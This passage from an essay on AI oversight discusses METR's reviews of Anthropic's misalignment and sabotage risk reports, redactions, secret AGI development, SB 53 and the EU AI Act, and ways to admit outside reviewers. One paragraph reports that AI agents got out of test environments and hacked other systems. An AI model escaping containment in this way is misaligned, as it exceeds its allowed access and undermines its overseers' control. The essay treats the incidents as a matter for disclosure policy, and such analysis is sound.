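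METR read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

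This doubt takes away much of the comfort in the verdict. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a reviewer reports "low" in 95% of the cases where it really is low. If the reviewer would also mistakenly report "low" in 40% of the high-risk cases, the verdict brings the reader's estimate down to

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%.

If the methods are so weak that the mistake happens in 80% of high-risk cases, the estimate falls only to 8.6%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer's opinion of the methods can matter more to a reader than the verdict. A verdict that depends on a model's limited capabilities also no longer holds when the next model is more capable.

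Confidential access changed what METR concluded. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned this only because METR told them, and they couldn't check whether METR had interpreted the examples correctly. The public version also looked more reassuring than the private one in its figure for the research speed-up. Two cases are too few to show a policy of concealment, and the same report contained plenty that was embarrassing, but they are a reason not to assume that redactions are neutral.

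Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review relatively lightweight and based it on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR said that the company made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication.

METR's access had been growing for a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public report omitted and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Access could also lead to corrections. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report's section on automated research, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

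In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and share their evidence and conclusions.

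The first big result appeared three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

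According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it all together.

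Outside readers would have been most useful where the evidence was ambiguous. A trusted reviewer can report what clear evidence shows and little is lost, but readers need to see ambiguous evidence in order to disagree about it. Cotra had made this argument in September, six weeks before her employer published a report that couldn't meet her standard. She wanted outsiders to be able to judge the hard scientific questions for themselves, without having to trust evaluators for anything beyond not lying. She also thought published evidence was the only good way to tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

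METR also used this access to write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So the arrangement does allow METR to contradict the company on an important point.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal connections with the people it reviews. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. The rules for accountants would bar many people with such ties from conducting an audit. These are good objections to treating METR as a regulator,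 but weaker objections to using it as a source of information, since its reports contained criticisms that a captured reviewer would probably have left out.

### Building AGI without telling anyone

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in April 2025 that training an AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. It would be unsafe because a small group of insiders, busy and under pressure, would have to decide whether the system was aligned, while most of the world's alignment researchers didn't know it existed. It would be unethical because the same few people would control an enormously powerful technology without everyone else's knowledge or consent. Yudkowsky asked for trustworthy command in his memo, but outsiders can't judge whether a project has it if the project hides its progress.

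The same month, Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on how companies use their best models before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. A company can set such a model to work on AI research. If each model speeds up work on the next, the company could pull far ahead while the public sees only its old products. The report raises concerns about losing control of these systems and about the power the company would gain. It proposes rules for internal use and selective disclosure to governments.

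Anthropic's August 2026 report covered unreleased models as well as released ones, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration.

The reply to Kokotajlo is that disclosure intensifies a race. A company that announces it has nearly built an AGI gives its rivals a reason to hurry and shows foreign intelligence services where to look. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support. For two hostile teams with *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows the other's too. But the model doesn't include inspection by outsiders. If disclosure let outsiders prevent a little over a fifth of the disasters, the 42% would fall to 33%. Nobody knows whether outsiders could prevent that many.

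Kokotajlo's opponents have a stronger case for keeping methods secret than for keeping a system's existence secret. Officials and reviewers can know that a system exists, roughly what it can do and why its builders think it is safe, without anyone publishing how to build it. Cotra gives a reason to include people outside the industry. They would suffer as much as anyone from a loss of control, but they stand to gain much less than a company's employees from going faster.

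### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. They must also regularly send the Office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal model use, which partly addresses Apollo's concern. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe the redactions in general terms and keep the full version for five years.

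The European Union's AI Act also relies mostly on disclosure to officials. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission, which must protect their trade secrets. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

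Neither law gives the public much more than companies already publish. The sensitive material goes to officials, so the benefit depends on how many of them can understand it. The laws may also be fragile. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei counts Anthropic's support for SB 53 among the sacrifices the company has made for safety.

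In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The European law may not cover these incidents, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption applies to such tests. If they are right, the law covers a model least during the period when Kokotajlo most wants outsiders to examine it.

Regulators learned of these incidents because the companies reported them. If the investigation that follows an honest report does a company more harm than staying silent would, the next company will be slower to search its transcripts. The usual remedy is to punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

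### Ways to let outsiders in

Vetted reviewers are the least disruptive option. At the leak rate used earlier, one in a thousand per person per month, five reviewers who work inside a project for three months add about a 1.5% chance of a leak. If each has an independent 20% chance of noticing a serious flaw, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will notice it. Most closed projects should accept that risk, and Kwa's team at MIRI would have done well to bring in even one critic. The same arrangement might have satisfied MIRI's donors.

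Reviewers' freedom to speak afterwards matters as much as their access to information. METR obtained the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. Such disclosures reveal almost nothing to a rival but help readers judge how far to rely on the published argument. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. In November it had to say nearly the opposite, which let readers adjust how far they relied on its findings.

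Staged release means telling a few people first and everyone later, as security researchers do with software flaws. OpenAI tried a version in February 2019, when it held back the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own copy, partly to show that holding back was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in software are often only about a month, whereas OpenAI's lasted several. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since a software maker spends the month writing a patch and nobody could write one to protect the public's trust in text. But it does show that a delay needs a purpose, which for an alignment flaw would be to give every affected laboratory time to change its training.

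Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has decided not to show any reviewer. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This protection works least well in the kind of project Yudkowsky described, where people know only what their own work requires. An engineer there may see one worrying result without knowing that three colleagues have seen others. For whistleblowing to work, a closed project has to let at least a few people see results from across its compartments, and protect those people especially well.

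Government inspection is the only one of these arrangements that a developer can't cancel. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Gyges points out that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Inspectors with legal powers could also compare laboratories with each other, which companies find hard to arrange among themselves. But they would need expertise like METR's, which few governments have outside bodies like AISI. They would also need some independence from the parts of government that want the technology. A state that depends on a laboratory to stay ahead of its enemies has reasons to accept a weak safety story, and may classify the evidence others would need to challenge it.
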